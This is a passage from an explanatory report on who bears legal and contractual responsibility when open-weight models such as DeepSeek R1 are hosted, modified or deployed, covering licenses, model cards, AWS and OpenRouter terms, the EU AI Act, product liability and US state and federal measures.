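Hosts don't always announce their changes, so a cheap monitor can help a customer decide when to run the larger test. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports three incidents in 2025 involving modified system prompts in the version of Grok on X. The method in that study can detect a single step of fine-tuning, but it needs log probabilities, and only 23% of the OpenRouter endpoints that the researchers could reach returned them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method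 that needs only the model's answers. Both methods compare an endpoint with its own past, so neither would detect that a host had served the wrong model from the start.

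## What do licenses, model cards and terms of service pass to the deployer?

The contracts leave most of the responsibility with the deployer, though some legal duties apply whatever a contract says. If the homework company builds its helper on DeepSeek R1, what it can expect from other companies depends on DeepSeek's license, the host's terms and, if it uses a router, the router's terms. A customer who catches a host changing a model can complain or switch to another host, but usually can't claim much under the contract.

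### Licenses

DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT license, a short text that software developers have used for decades. Anyone may use, modify and sell the model "without restriction", as long as copies come with the copyright notice and the license text. DeepSeek supplies the model "as is", gives no warranty and accepts no liability. (ScanCode LicenseDB's *Modified MIT License* has the same basic wording in the version that Moonshot adapted for Kimi K2.)

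A host can remove DeepSeek-R1's refusals, add a political slant or round the weights to 4 bits without breaking the model's license. It may not have to mention DeepSeek either. The license notice only has to accompany copies of the model, and a host that sells the model's answers probably isn't distributing copies.

Meta's license for Llama includes an acceptable-use policy, which forbids uses such as developing weapons or writing malware. Anyone who breaks the policy, including a host or deployer, can lose the right to use the model. But the policy mainly covers what people do with Llama and doesn't require a host to run a filter. Meta also can't see the traffic on other companies' servers, so it would usually have to learn of a violation from someone else.

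Several newer licenses add conditions for businesses, and most of these are about money or credit.

| Model | License | Main conditions beyond keeping the notice |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | MIT | None |
| Llama 4 | Meta's own | Acceptable-use policy; companies with over 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Apache 2.0 | OpenAI's usage policy |
| Kimi K2 | Modified MIT | Very large products must display the name "Kimi K2" |
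| Kimi K3 | Moonshot's own | Hosts with over $20 million in annual revenue need a separate agreement |
| MiniMax M2.7 | "MIT-style" | Commercial users need written permission and must display the model's name |

Kimi K2's license requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. Maffulli (2025) raised this condition on an open-source mailing list in *A new kind of badgeware license?* Badgeware is software whose license makes companies display its maker's name. Such a clause lets users know whose model they are using. Customers of Cursor's Composer 2 didn't learn this at launch, although BestHub reports that Kimi K2.5, the model underneath Composer 2, had the same condition. That doesn't prove a breach, because Kimi's developer, Moonshot, said it had authorized Cursor's use, and a private agreement can replace the terms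 of a public license.

Kimi K3's condition gives Moonshot much more control over hosts. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* calls the revenue threshold "comically low" and notes that almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and its weights take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), so few users can run it themselves. Most have to use a host, and most hosts have to sign an agreement with Moonshot. Moonshot could use those agreements to require filters or abuse reports. But only hosts above the revenue threshold have to sign, so a small host can serve K3 with no safeguards and without contacting Moonshot.

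### Model cards

Developers usually put advice about missing safeguards in a model card, a document that describes a model's abilities, limits and risks. The advice isn't normally binding unless a contract makes it so.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card* warns that in some contexts "developers and enterprises will need to implement extra safeguards" to match the protections in OpenAI's own products. ("Developers" here means people who build products with the model.) OpenAI notes that it can't add protections or revoke access once it has released the weights. It called the document a model card rather than a system card because other companies would build gpt-oss into many different systems.

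This is candid, but it doesn't settle whether the host or the deployer should do the work. A host may leave filtering to its customers while a customer assumes that the host has a filter. The work can also be too much for a small company, since the best safeguards on closed models took a long time to build. OpenAI has at least published gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that sort content according to a written policy. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* recommends using them to sort content this way, so a host or deployer could make them part of a filter.

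Microsoft is more specific in its Azure card for DeepSeek-R1-0528. It says that it and outside researchers found R1 "less aligned than other models", meaning R1 seems to have had less safety training. Microsoft links this to a higher risk of harmful content and lower scores on safety and jailbreak tests. It recommends Azure's content filter, which it applies by default, and tells customers to run their own evaluations "on production systems".

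The warning is useful because it comes from a company that sells access to the model. But the card's scores are for knowledge and reasoning, so a customer learns that R1 is less safe than other models, but not by how much. The same page advertises Azure's selected models as "Secure and managed by Microsoft", with "no third-party dependencies". These phrases probably refer to the infrastructure and billing, but a hurried buyer could easily take them as a promise about the model's answers.

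A company that modifies a model can pass on duties too. Microsoft retrained R1 to remove its censorship and released the result as MAI-DS-R1. In the model card, Microsoft advises developers to add content filters and continuous monitoring, and to have people or automated checks review outputs in sensitive settings. It also warns that the model's answers about Chinese politics could conflict with local laws or platform rules, and leaves compliance to "operators", which could mean hosts, deployers or both. A company that offers the model where such answers are illegal therefore has to deal with the consequences of Microsoft's change.

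### DeepSeek on Amazon's cloud

AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* lists DeepSeek's open-weight R1, V3.1 and V3.2-Exp among the models that AWS itself sells. AWS still classes them as "Third-Party Content", and for each model's additional terms it links to DeepSeek's license file on Hugging Face.

Under its service terms, AWS treats whatever a customer generates as the customer's own content. Its customer agreement, updated in June (AWS, 2026), makes customers responsible for their content and their users' conduct, and requires them to ensure that neither breaks the law or AWS's policies. If R1 on Bedrock gives a pupil instructions for making an explosive, those instructions are the homework company's content under the contract, although DeepSeek trained the model and AWS ran it.

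If the pupil's parents sue AWS over the helper, the homework company generally has to pay for AWS's defense and any losses, with no cap. AWS, by contrast, gives no warranty on third-party content, excludes indirect losses, and limits most of its own liability to what the customer paid for the service over the previous 12 months. Under that limit, a company that spends $1,500 a month could recover at most $18,000.

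AWS offers customers more protection when they use its own models. It will defend them against claims that output from models such as Amazon Nova infringes intellectual property, but its list of covered services includes none of DeepSeek's models. Customers lose this protection if they don't turn on available filters or if their own fine-tuning caused the infringement. AWS could in principle also offer some protection for harmful output to customers who use its filters.

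Closed models come with more legal backing in some respects. Anthropic sells Claude on Bedrock under its own terms and defends paying customers against intellectual property claims over the output. But it supplies outputs "as is" and makes the customer responsible for deciding whether they suit the purpose. A homework company that chose Claude would have an agreement with the model's developer, but no promise that the model would refuse a given request.

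DeepSeek's license sets no limits on use, but AWS adds some that apply only on its own service. Its responsible AI policy forbids uses such as intentional disinformation, unlawful tracking and sexual imagery of people without their consent, even when the customer uses a third-party model (AWS, 2025).

AWS reserves the right to change its services. It must give customers 30 days' notice of a price increase on a service they already use, 90 days' notice of a worse service-level agreement, and normally 12 months' notice before it discontinues a material function. None of these notice requirements clearly covers a new default system prompt, lower precision or a different chat template. The service commitment in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* (2023) concerns the share of each month that Bedrock is available, so an endpoint could still meet it after the model stopped refusing any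 requests.

The chain of terms may extend past the deployer to other companies. Hyland, a business software company, uses its *Additional AI Terms* (2026) to pass AWS's service terms and the terms of any applicable third-party model on to its customers. A customer of such a vendor may have to follow several links to reach a license in which the developer makes no promises.

### Specialist hosts

Specialist hosts seem to follow the same approach. According to ConductAtlas' *Third-Party Model Terms Incorporation*, Together AI requires customers to comply with each model's own terms, which take priority if they conflict with Together's. ConductAtlas' *Together AI Terms of Service* reports that in October 2026 Together added a link to the license for Meta's Muse-Spark-Open model. ConductAtlas also reports that Together caps its obligation to cover customers' claims at $1 million. ConductAtlas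 is an automated tracker that uses a model to write its commentary, so a customer should check these points in the contract itself.

In an agreement on Microsoft's marketplace, Wallaroo Labs, which offers software for running models, makes the rare statement that its open-source models "have not been customized, trained, or modified in any way". Read literally, that would rule out de-censoring and probably quantization, but it wouldn't clearly rule out a hidden system prompt or a filter, since neither changes the model itself. Wallaroo also disclaims responsibility for the outputs. Doing both is reasonable, because a host can know whether it has altered a model even if it can't predict everything the model will write.

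### The router's terms

OpenRouter's *Terms of Service* (2026) make customers "solely responsible for evaluating outputs" and for adding human review and safeguards. Customers must also decide whether each model suits their purpose, including any high-risk or customer-facing use.

OpenRouter's customers accept the terms for each model they use, and must make their own users and customers comply too. OpenRouter lets each provider change its terms at any time, and treats continued use as acceptance. Under default routing, OpenRouter chooses among many hosts, and a company may be agreeing to the terms of whichever one gets the request, so it could have many sets of terms to read. If the company pins its requests to one host, it has only one set to read.

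The duty to evaluate outputs also conflicts with a restriction on testing. OpenRouter forbids "red teaming" without its prior written approval, which it defines as prompt injection, jailbreaking or other adversarial action meant to compromise a model or violate its terms. The homework company can check whether its helper refuses harmless chemistry questions or slants an answer about Taiwan, but it needs approval to run a weekly set of jailbreaks. Harmful requests that don't use a jailbreak might also count as red teaming if a model's terms forbid them.

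OpenRouter says that many models' terms forbid red teaming, and that unauthorized tests will trigger monitoring systems and probably lead providers to close the account. A host can't easily distinguish a tester from an attacker, so asking for advance notice is sensible. OpenRouter often responds to requests within five business days, but it approves only legitimate research, case by case. A deployer whose request is turned down is still responsible for how the model responds to jailbreaks.

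OpenRouter's terms let it change its service at any time without notice. They also disclaim liability for any "degradation or modification" of a model that results from a provider's acts. Suppose a host quietly switches to a 4-bit copy that refuses less, and a pupil gets hurt after following the helper's instructions. If the parents sue OpenRouter, the homework company has to cover OpenRouter's costs. If the company then tries to recover its own losses from OpenRouter, it faces the disclaimer and a cap of $100 or the past year's payments, whichever is higher. The host probably disclaims liability too, and DeepSeek does so through the MIT license.

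Larger customers get somewhat better terms. OpenRouter warrants in its *Enterprise Access Agreement* (2026) that the service will work as documented. If it doesn't, and OpenRouter fails to fix the problem within 60 days, the customer can leave with a partial refund. This might help a customer that restricted its requests to 8-bit hosts but found OpenRouter sending them to hosts listed as 4-bit. It probably wouldn't help if a host had falsely listed itself as 8-bit.

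OpenRouter's enterprise agreement makes the company responsible for its subcontractors but doesn't count model providers as subcontractors. Its intellectual property cover excludes model outputs. The customer is responsible for third-party claims that arise from relying on an output, and for claims over OpenRouter's "failure to suspend" the customer's own access to a model. The restrictions don't mention red teaming, but they forbid breaking any model's terms, and those terms could prohibit it.

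| Question | AWS, for DeepSeek on Bedrock | OpenRouter, standard terms | OpenRouter, enterprise terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to make sure outputs are acceptable? | The customer | The customer, but jailbreak tests need approval | The customer |
| Who covers third-party claims over harmful output? | Generally the customer | The customer | The customer |
| Does the customer get notice of a change in a model's behavior? | No clear right to it | No | No clear right to it |
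| Is there a promise that the model matches the original? | No | No | No, only that the service works as documented |
| What is the usual limit on what the company owes? | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is higher | 12 months' fees, or $500,000 for certain claims |

### "Shared responsibility"

Cloud companies have long divided security between themselves and their customers under the shared responsibility model. AWS calls its part security "of" the cloud, which includes the buildings, machines and basic software. The customer handles security "in" the cloud, which includes passwords, access rights and the customer's own applications. AWS is therefore responsible if someone steals a disk from its data center, while the customer is responsible for accidentally making a folder of medical records public.

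This works well when each side can control what it is responsible for. The customer with the medical records could see the folder's setting, change it and rely on it to stay changed. The homework company has similar control over some AI safeguards. It writes its own system prompt, decides whether pupils see the model's reasoning, and can turn on Bedrock's guardrails. It seems fair to hold the company responsible if it leaves an available filter off.

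This way of assigning responsibility works poorly when the host causes the problem. A deployer cannot see the weights, the chat template or the text that a host adds on its own servers, or prevent the host from changing them. A company could test its assistant thoroughly one day and be running a different configuration the next, while remaining contractually responsible for the answers.

Hosts can reply that only the deployer knows who the users are and what the product is for. An explanation of how two cleaning products react to form a toxic gas suits a safety trainer but may not suit a ten-year-old, and the host may not know which of them asked. If the host filtered every customer's traffic as though a child might be reading, it would block work by chemists, doctors and crime novelists. A host that serves thousands of products also can't test them all, while each deployer only has to test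 its own.

Deployers know their users, which is a good reason to make them judge whether a model suits their purposes. But that knowledge doesn't help them discover that the host has moved to 4-bit weights, so it doesn't justify letting the host change the model without telling anyone. The host already knows about the change and could easily disclose it.

Hosts update their software constantly, and announcing every routine update would send customers too many notices. A host could instead announce only changes to the weights, precision, chat template, default system prompt and filters, which are most likely to affect what a model refuses. Large customers may be able to negotiate a clause requiring these notices, but a homework company that spends $1,500 a month will probably have to accept the standard terms.

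## What does the law require of hosts, modifiers and deployers?

As of December 2026, no general law in the European Union or the United States seems to require a host to preserve an open-weight model's refusals or to tell customers when they change. European law puts duties on companies that make models or build products with them, so a host that does neither has few duties. The new American state laws on advanced AI cover only the largest developers. Hosts and modifiers face more legal risk when someone gets hurt, because a contract that shifts costs between companies usually can't stop an injured person from suing.

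### Who counts as a provider in the EU

The EU's AI Act distinguishes general-purpose AI models, such as DeepSeek R1, from AI systems, which are applications built on models. The provider of either is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. A "deployer" is an organization that uses an AI system in its work. So the homework company, which engineers would call a deployer, is legally the provider of an AI system, and a school that uses the helper in class is the deployer.

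If the helper runs on someone else's model, the model's developer normally keeps the duties that concern the model. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* notes one exception, for developers that explicitly exclude the EU market. Those duties then pass to the company that brings the model into the EU as part of its own product. Meta's Llama 4 license comes close to such an exclusion. It gives no rights to companies based in the EU, but it lets Europeans use products that contain the model.

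The Act has no separate role for hosts. A host that serves R1 unchanged hasn't developed it, so it isn't the model's provider. The Act regulates "distributors", but only those that supply AI systems, and it treats a model without a user interface as a component of a system. A company that only sells API access to other companies' models could therefore be neither a provider nor a distributor, although it can change more of a model's behavior than anyone else in the supply chain. If it also runs a chat page under its own name, it becomes the provider of that system.

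The provider of a general-purpose model has to document it, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. None of these duties concerns what the model refuses. A provider has to test for serious dangers and reduce them only if its model has "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, and the European Commission can designate other models. DeepSeek-V3's training took about a third of that, so unless the Commission designates V3, DeepSeek has no duty under these rules to make it refuse a request for bomb instructions.

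The duties for new models began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Providers of models already on the market, including R1 and the versions that Perplexity and Microsoft retrained, have until August 2027 to comply.

### The open-source exemptions

Open-weight developers can often skip the first two of those duties, documenting the model and giving information to companies that build on it. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the exemption excludes models with systemic risk and requires a license that lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model without commercial restrictions. The developer also can't charge for commercial use under a second license. Collecting users' personal data in exchange for access counts as charging, unless the developer needs the data strictly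 for security.

DeepSeek R1's MIT license easily meets the license condition. Kimi K3 and MiniMax M2.7 probably don't qualify, because larger hosts of Kimi K3 need a separate agreement with Moonshot and commercial users of M2.7 need written permission. Moonshot and MiniMax may therefore owe European companies more information about their models than DeepSeek does.

The usual reason for the exemption is that an open release already lets outsiders examine the model. This reasoning applies better to ordinary software, whose code a programmer can read, than to a file of several hundred billion numbers. Naseh and colleagues needed thousands of prompts to map what R1 censors. A host or a homework company would benefit from a plain account of a model's known weaknesses, but the law doesn't require DeepSeek to supply one for R1.

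A second exemption covers whole AI systems released under free and open-source licenses. It doesn't apply to high-risk systems, to prohibited uses, or to systems with transparency duties, such as chatbots. The homework company must make sure pupils know they are talking to an AI unless this is obvious, but it doesn't have to tell them which model is answering.

### Becoming the provider of a high-risk system

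The Act has much stricter rules for systems used for certain sensitive purposes, which it calls high-risk. In education, these purposes include deciding who gets a place at a school and evaluating what students have learned. A system that explains chemistry is probably not high-risk, but one that schools use to grade exams would be.

A company that didn't build a high-risk system can become its legal provider in three ways:

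- It puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market. A software company that rebrands another firm's exam grader takes on the provider's duties, although a contract can divide the work differently.
- It substantially modifies such a system, meaning that it makes a change which the original assessment didn't foresee and which affects whether the system complies with the Act.
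- It gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose, for instance by adapting a general chatbot to grade exams.

The original provider is then no longer responsible for that particular system, but it must cooperate with the new provider and give it the necessary information, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk use.

The second route might apply to a host. Suppose an exam-grading system runs on a hosted model, and the host switches to a 4-bit copy that grades essays differently. The rule covers any third party that makes a substantial modification, so the system's maker could argue that it covers the host. The host would reply that it changed a model, not a grading system, and didn't know what its customer was using the model for. No court seems to have decided a case like this.

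The Act requires builders of high-risk systems to have a written agreement with the suppliers of their components and services, covering the information and technical access the builders need to comply. The maker of an exam grader, unlike the homework company, could use this rule to demand notice before a host changes the model's weights or precision. The rule exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools, but not suppliers of general-purpose models.

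The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026. In late 2025 the Commission proposed postponing most of them for uses such as education, until December 2027 at the latest. A company that changes roles in one of these ways may therefore not have the full set of duties yet.

Whether a company becomes the provider of a model it modifies depends on how much it changes the model. Renaming the model isn't enough, because the rebranding rule covers high-risk systems, not models. Cursor therefore didn't become a model provider just by selling a retrained Kimi under the name Composer 2.

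### A third of the original computing power

The AI Act doesn't define how much someone has to change a general-purpose model before it counts as a new one. The European Commission (2025) addressed this in guidelines that it published in July 2025. As CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains, a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines offer an indicative test based on computing power. If $C_{\text{orig}}$ is the number of operations used to train the original and $C_{\text{mod}}$ the number used to modify it, the modifier becomes a provider when

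$$C_{\text{mod}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\,C_{\text{orig}}.$$

Perplexity's R1 1776 shows how far a change in safety behavior can fall below this line. A common approximation for the operations needed to train a model is

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters that the model uses for each token and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The factor of 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to process a token and four to work out how to adjust the weights. DeepSeek-V3, on which R1 is based, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so

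$$C_{\text{orig}} \approx 6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}.$$

A third of that is about $1.1 \times 10^{24}$. (DeepSeek's further training of R1 would raise the figure somewhat.) Perplexity hasn't published its number of training tokens. Assume 100 million, or 2,500 for each of its reported 40,000 prompts. Then

$$C_{\text{mod}} \approx 6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times 10^{8} \approx 2.2 \times 10^{19},$$

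which is about 50,000 times below the threshold. Going through the data ten times would still leave it 5,000 times below. Microsoft used about 460,000 examples for MAI-DS-R1, and at the same length a single pass through them would fall short by a factor of about 4,300. To reach the threshold, Perplexity would have had to train on nearly 5 trillion tokens.

Composer 2 seems to exceed the threshold. Cursor has said that only a quarter of the computing power behind it went into the original Kimi. If so, the later training used three times as much as the original, or nine times the threshold. Under this test, Cursor would therefore probably become a model provider for a product it retrained to write better code, assuming Composer 2 is general enough to count as a general-purpose model. Perplexity would not become one, even though it retrained a model to change what it says about Chinese politics.

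According to the law firm Freshfields, modifiers who don't know how much computing power went into the original model should use a threshold of a third of $10^{25}$ operations if the model has systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ if it doesn't. The second threshold is 33 times lower than the one for DeepSeek-V3, so modifiers of a model without systemic risk may face a stricter test if they don't know the original's computing power. R1 1776 would still be about 1,500 times below the second threshold.

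The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that modifiers should become providers only in exceptional circumstances. The Commission has good reason to set the threshold this high, because hobbyists and companies publish huge numbers of fine-tuned models, most with only minor changes. Making every company that tunes a model on its customer emails write a copyright policy and a summary of training data would achieve very little.

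Computing power, though, is a poor measure of changes to safety behavior. Removing the refusals of Zhipu's newest model reportedly cost about $4,400. If all of that went on computing, at $2 an hour for a chip that performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second, it would buy about $3.2 \times 10^{21}$ operations, roughly a thousandth of the fallback threshold for models with systemic risk. Quantizing a model, changing its system prompt or switching off a filter normally involves no training.

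The broader test could still lead to a different answer, because the one-third figure is only indicative. The Commission could decide that removing the refusals from a model that is very capable at hacking significantly changes its systemic risk, even if doing so took very little computing power. That would be harder to argue about changes to a model's political answers, which have little to do with its generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

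According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a modifier who crosses the threshold has duties only for the modification, so Perplexity would have had to describe its own training data, but not DeepSeek's. The threshold applies only to modifiers other than the original developer. If DeepSeek had made the same changes itself, the law would have treated the result as the same model, regardless of how much computing it used.

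### Product liability in the EU

The AI Act mostly sets duties that authorities enforce. A person who gets hurt is more likely to rely on product liability law, which the EU's new Product Liability Directive changes considerably. Member states must put the directive into national law by December 9, 2026, and it covers products that companies place on the market after that date. Older products stay under the 1985 rules.

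The new directive explicitly treats software as a product, including software used over the internet. A claimant has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, taking into account who will foreseeably use it. People can therefore expect a homework helper for pupils to have stricter safeguards on toxic gases than a tool for professional chemists.

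If the helper tells a pupil to mix two cleaning products and the gas injures her, she can claim against the homework company as the helper's manufacturer. She may also have a claim against the host, because the directive covers makers of defective components, including digital services that a product needs to work. A hosted endpoint seems to qualify. If both companies are liable, she can claim the full amount from either.

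DeepSeek's liability is less certain. The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. DeepSeek also sells access to its models, so a court might find that publishing the weights was part of its commercial activity. If the exclusion applies, the companies that built the free model into their products remain liable.

Modifiers could be liable under a test that doesn't depend on computing power. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it counts as its manufacturer. Where product safety law sets no threshold of its own, a modification is substantial if it meets two conditions:

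1. It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment didn't foresee.
2. It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

Removing a model's refusals of dangerous requests would probably meet the second condition, even if it cost only $4,400. The first is harder to meet, because a developer that publishes weights for others to retrain may well have foreseen such changes. A modifier could cite a warning in the developer's model card as evidence that it did. A modifier also isn't liable for a defect in a part of the product that it didn't change. Perplexity might escape liability for R1's dangerous chemistry advice if it could show that the advice came from the original weights and that its political retraining hadn't made the advice worse.

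The directive also helps claimants find out what a host changed. Courts can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has shown that the claim is plausible. In the pupil's case, that evidence might include the host's system prompt, its precision settings and records of when it changed them. If the host refuses, the court must presume that its product was defective.

The directive bars companies from using a contract to exclude or limit their liability to an injured person, so disclaimers don't protect them from the pupil's claim. AWS's cap of 12 months' fees or OpenRouter's $100 minimum would still affect how the companies split the cost among themselves afterwards.

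The pupil's biggest obstacle may be a dispute over whether bad advice can be a defective product. The directive's preamble states that information is not a product. In a 2021 case under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice held that an Austrian newspaper wasn't liable for a defective product after its health column mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A host could argue that a chatbot's answer is the same kind of information. The pupil could reply that the defect is in the software, which lacked a working safeguard, and not in a piece of published text. Her argument seems stronger if she can point to a specific failure, such as a filter the host switched off, but the courts will have to decide.

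Many complaints about hosted models fall outside the directive. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data, and only individuals can claim. A reader who gets the Chinese government's account of Tiananmen Square has no claim, and neither does a company that loses customers because its model started refusing harmless questions.

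### American state laws on advanced AI

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers only models whose training took more than $10^{26}$ operations. A company counts as a frontier developer only if it used, or intends to use, that much computation itself. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework.

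SB 53 doesn't apply to a host that only serves a model, because the host has trained nothing. It doesn't apply to modifiers either, unless their own training uses more compute than the law's threshold. That threshold is about 4.5 million times the $2.2 \times 10^{19}$ operations assumed for R1 1776, and about 30 times the compute used even for DeepSeek-V3's original training.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier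 developers, beginning in 2028.

Both laws regulate large companies as developers of frontier models, so they don't seem to cover a company merely because it hosts or lightly retrains another company's model. Some cloud companies also train advanced models. New York's RAISE Act could require such a company to produce a safety framework for its own model but impose no duties on it for a DeepSeek model hosted on the same servers.

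Other laws apply to the finished service, whoever trained the model. California's SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots, which people use for company or emotional support, to have a protocol for users who talk about suicide. An operator has this duty even if Alibaba trained the model or another company hosts it. If the host weakens the model's responses to suicidal users, the operator may need to add its own filter to comply.

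Some general laws also apply to hosts. The Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive business practices, which could include advertising one model and secretly serving another. The Act would be harder to apply to a host that serves the model it advertises but changes the system prompt without disclosing it. Federal law also requires online service providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know about it, but doesn't require them to search for it.

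### Suing the supplier of a model

The most relevant American ruling so far is in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the makers of Character.AI, a service where people talk to chatbots that play characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She also sued Google, alleging it had contributed to the underlying technology. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida largely refused to dismiss the case. The judge let product liability claims over the app's design proceed, along with the claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component.

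This was an early ruling on whether the claims could go ahead, so the judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, and no court decided whether Google was liable. The ruling still shows that a company can't count on having a case dismissed early just because someone else's name is on the product.

American courts often hold a component's supplier liable if the component itself was defective, or if the supplier played a substantial part in building it into a product and this made the product defective. The second ground fits poorly when a developer publishes weights and has no further contact with the product's maker. It fits much better when a host helps a customer choose, fine-tune and configure a model for a children's app. A host that sells the same endpoint to everyone is somewhere in between, and a claimant would probably have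 to show that the endpoint itself was defective.

A supplier can also be liable for what its software does on a customer's behalf. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant alleged that screening tools from Workday, a software company, discriminated against him. In 2024, a federal judge in California allowed the claims to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as an agent of the employers who used the tools. That reasoning fits a company that supplies a complete hiring tool better than one that only hosts the model inside it.

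Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI can't avoid liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law explicitly covers modifiers, and it may also cover a host that uses a model to provide its service. Defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that another company was more at fault. In a case about a hosted model, arguments over which company was more at fault would probably take up much of the trial.

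### Chinese models and the federal government

Federal action on open-weight models has concentrated on where they come from. Most of it either binds only the government or binds nobody yet.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1532 of the 2026 defense act | Law | Mainly the government |
| Homeland Security order on DeepSeek | Issued in October 2026 | Federal civilian agencies |
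| No Adversarial AI Act | Bill | Nobody yet; it would cover federal systems |
| Public disclosure of Chinese models | Under discussion in the administration | Nobody yet; it would cover companies |
| House committees' report | Recommendations | Nobody |
| NSA, CISA and FBI advisory | Published warning | Nobody |

Whether these measures cover a hosted model depends on their wording. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* summarizes the defense act as covering AI developed by DeepSeek or by High Flyer, the investment firm behind it. That definition covers R1 even when an American company hosts it. It is less clear whether it covers R1 1776, since Perplexity developed part of that model. A provision on intelligence agencies, also summarized by AGORA, bans the DeepSeek "application" and any successor application or service. That wording fits DeepSeek's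 own app much better than a copy of its weights on Amazon's cloud.

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House's China committee, said the October order bans DeepSeek technology from the systems of all federal civilian agencies (House Select Committee on China, *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems*, 2026). In the same statement, he promoted the No Adversarial AI Act, a bill that would extend the ban to all models from countries the US treats as adversaries. Without such a law, agencies' treatment of Chinese models can vary widely. Reuters found in September that a government website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026).

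### The House report

The two House committees that investigated Cursor's maker, Anysphere, published their report on November 20, 2026. They had begun in April with letters to Anysphere and Airbnb, and in July the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation into Security Risks* (2026) announced a similar letter to DoorDash. The committees also received classified briefings and consulted AI developers and security executives. Bot Mutiny read about 20 of the report's 50 pages and found no allegation in them that any of the three companies had broken the law.

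DoorDash's answers show how hard it can be for a company to know which models it is running. Its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. The company had authorized 25 families of Chinese models and put them to more than trivial use, which it defined as at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs. Such a threshold makes an inventory manageable, but a model that costs much less to run can still handle sensitive messages.

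The chairmen compare Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later paid $5 billion to remove. DoorDash's experience only partly supports the comparison. The company told the committees that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch most other uses almost immediately. Replacing a model requires no physical work, but, as the House Homeland Security Committee points out, copies that others have adapted and renamed are much harder to trace than equipment.

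The report groups its 12 recommendations under five headings, one of which is "Know What Is Running." *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists several of the recommendations, including two that fit this heading closely: a standard for recording where a model comes from, and an AI bill of materials, which lists the components in an AI product. The report also recommends systematic evaluations of Chinese models.

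Cursor's customers would have seen Kimi K2.5 listed in a bill of materials when Composer 2 launched. They would have learned much less about safety behavior if the list gave only the original model's name. The homework company would also need to know what the host had changed, and the list would go out of date with every further change. A useful standard would therefore have to cover the model's origins and any changes after launch.

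The report's strongest proposals would ban Chinese-developed models from federal systems and contract work, with a narrow process for exceptions, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. These proposals would not bind hosts or deployers unless Congress or an agency acted on them. *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) quotes the committee chairmen's letter to DoorDash, in which they acknowledge that companies choose the models for their competitive capabilities, lower costs and greater customization.

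### The federal advisory and the disclosure plan

The House report draws on a joint advisory that the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI released on September 8, 2026. The advisory names six companies, according to WaterISAC's *Joint Advisory* (2026): DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies accuse them of large-scale distillation, which here means training their own models on huge numbers of answers from American ones. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling this "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the advisory lists which American models each company targeted and how it disguised its requests.

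These accusations concern how the companies built their models and don't show whether a hosted copy refuses dangerous requests. An advisory doesn't forbid anyone to serve the models, but it could lead to rules that do. AsiaOne reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the government could sanction Chinese AI companies found to have stolen intellectual property through distillation, though officials had not done so by late November.

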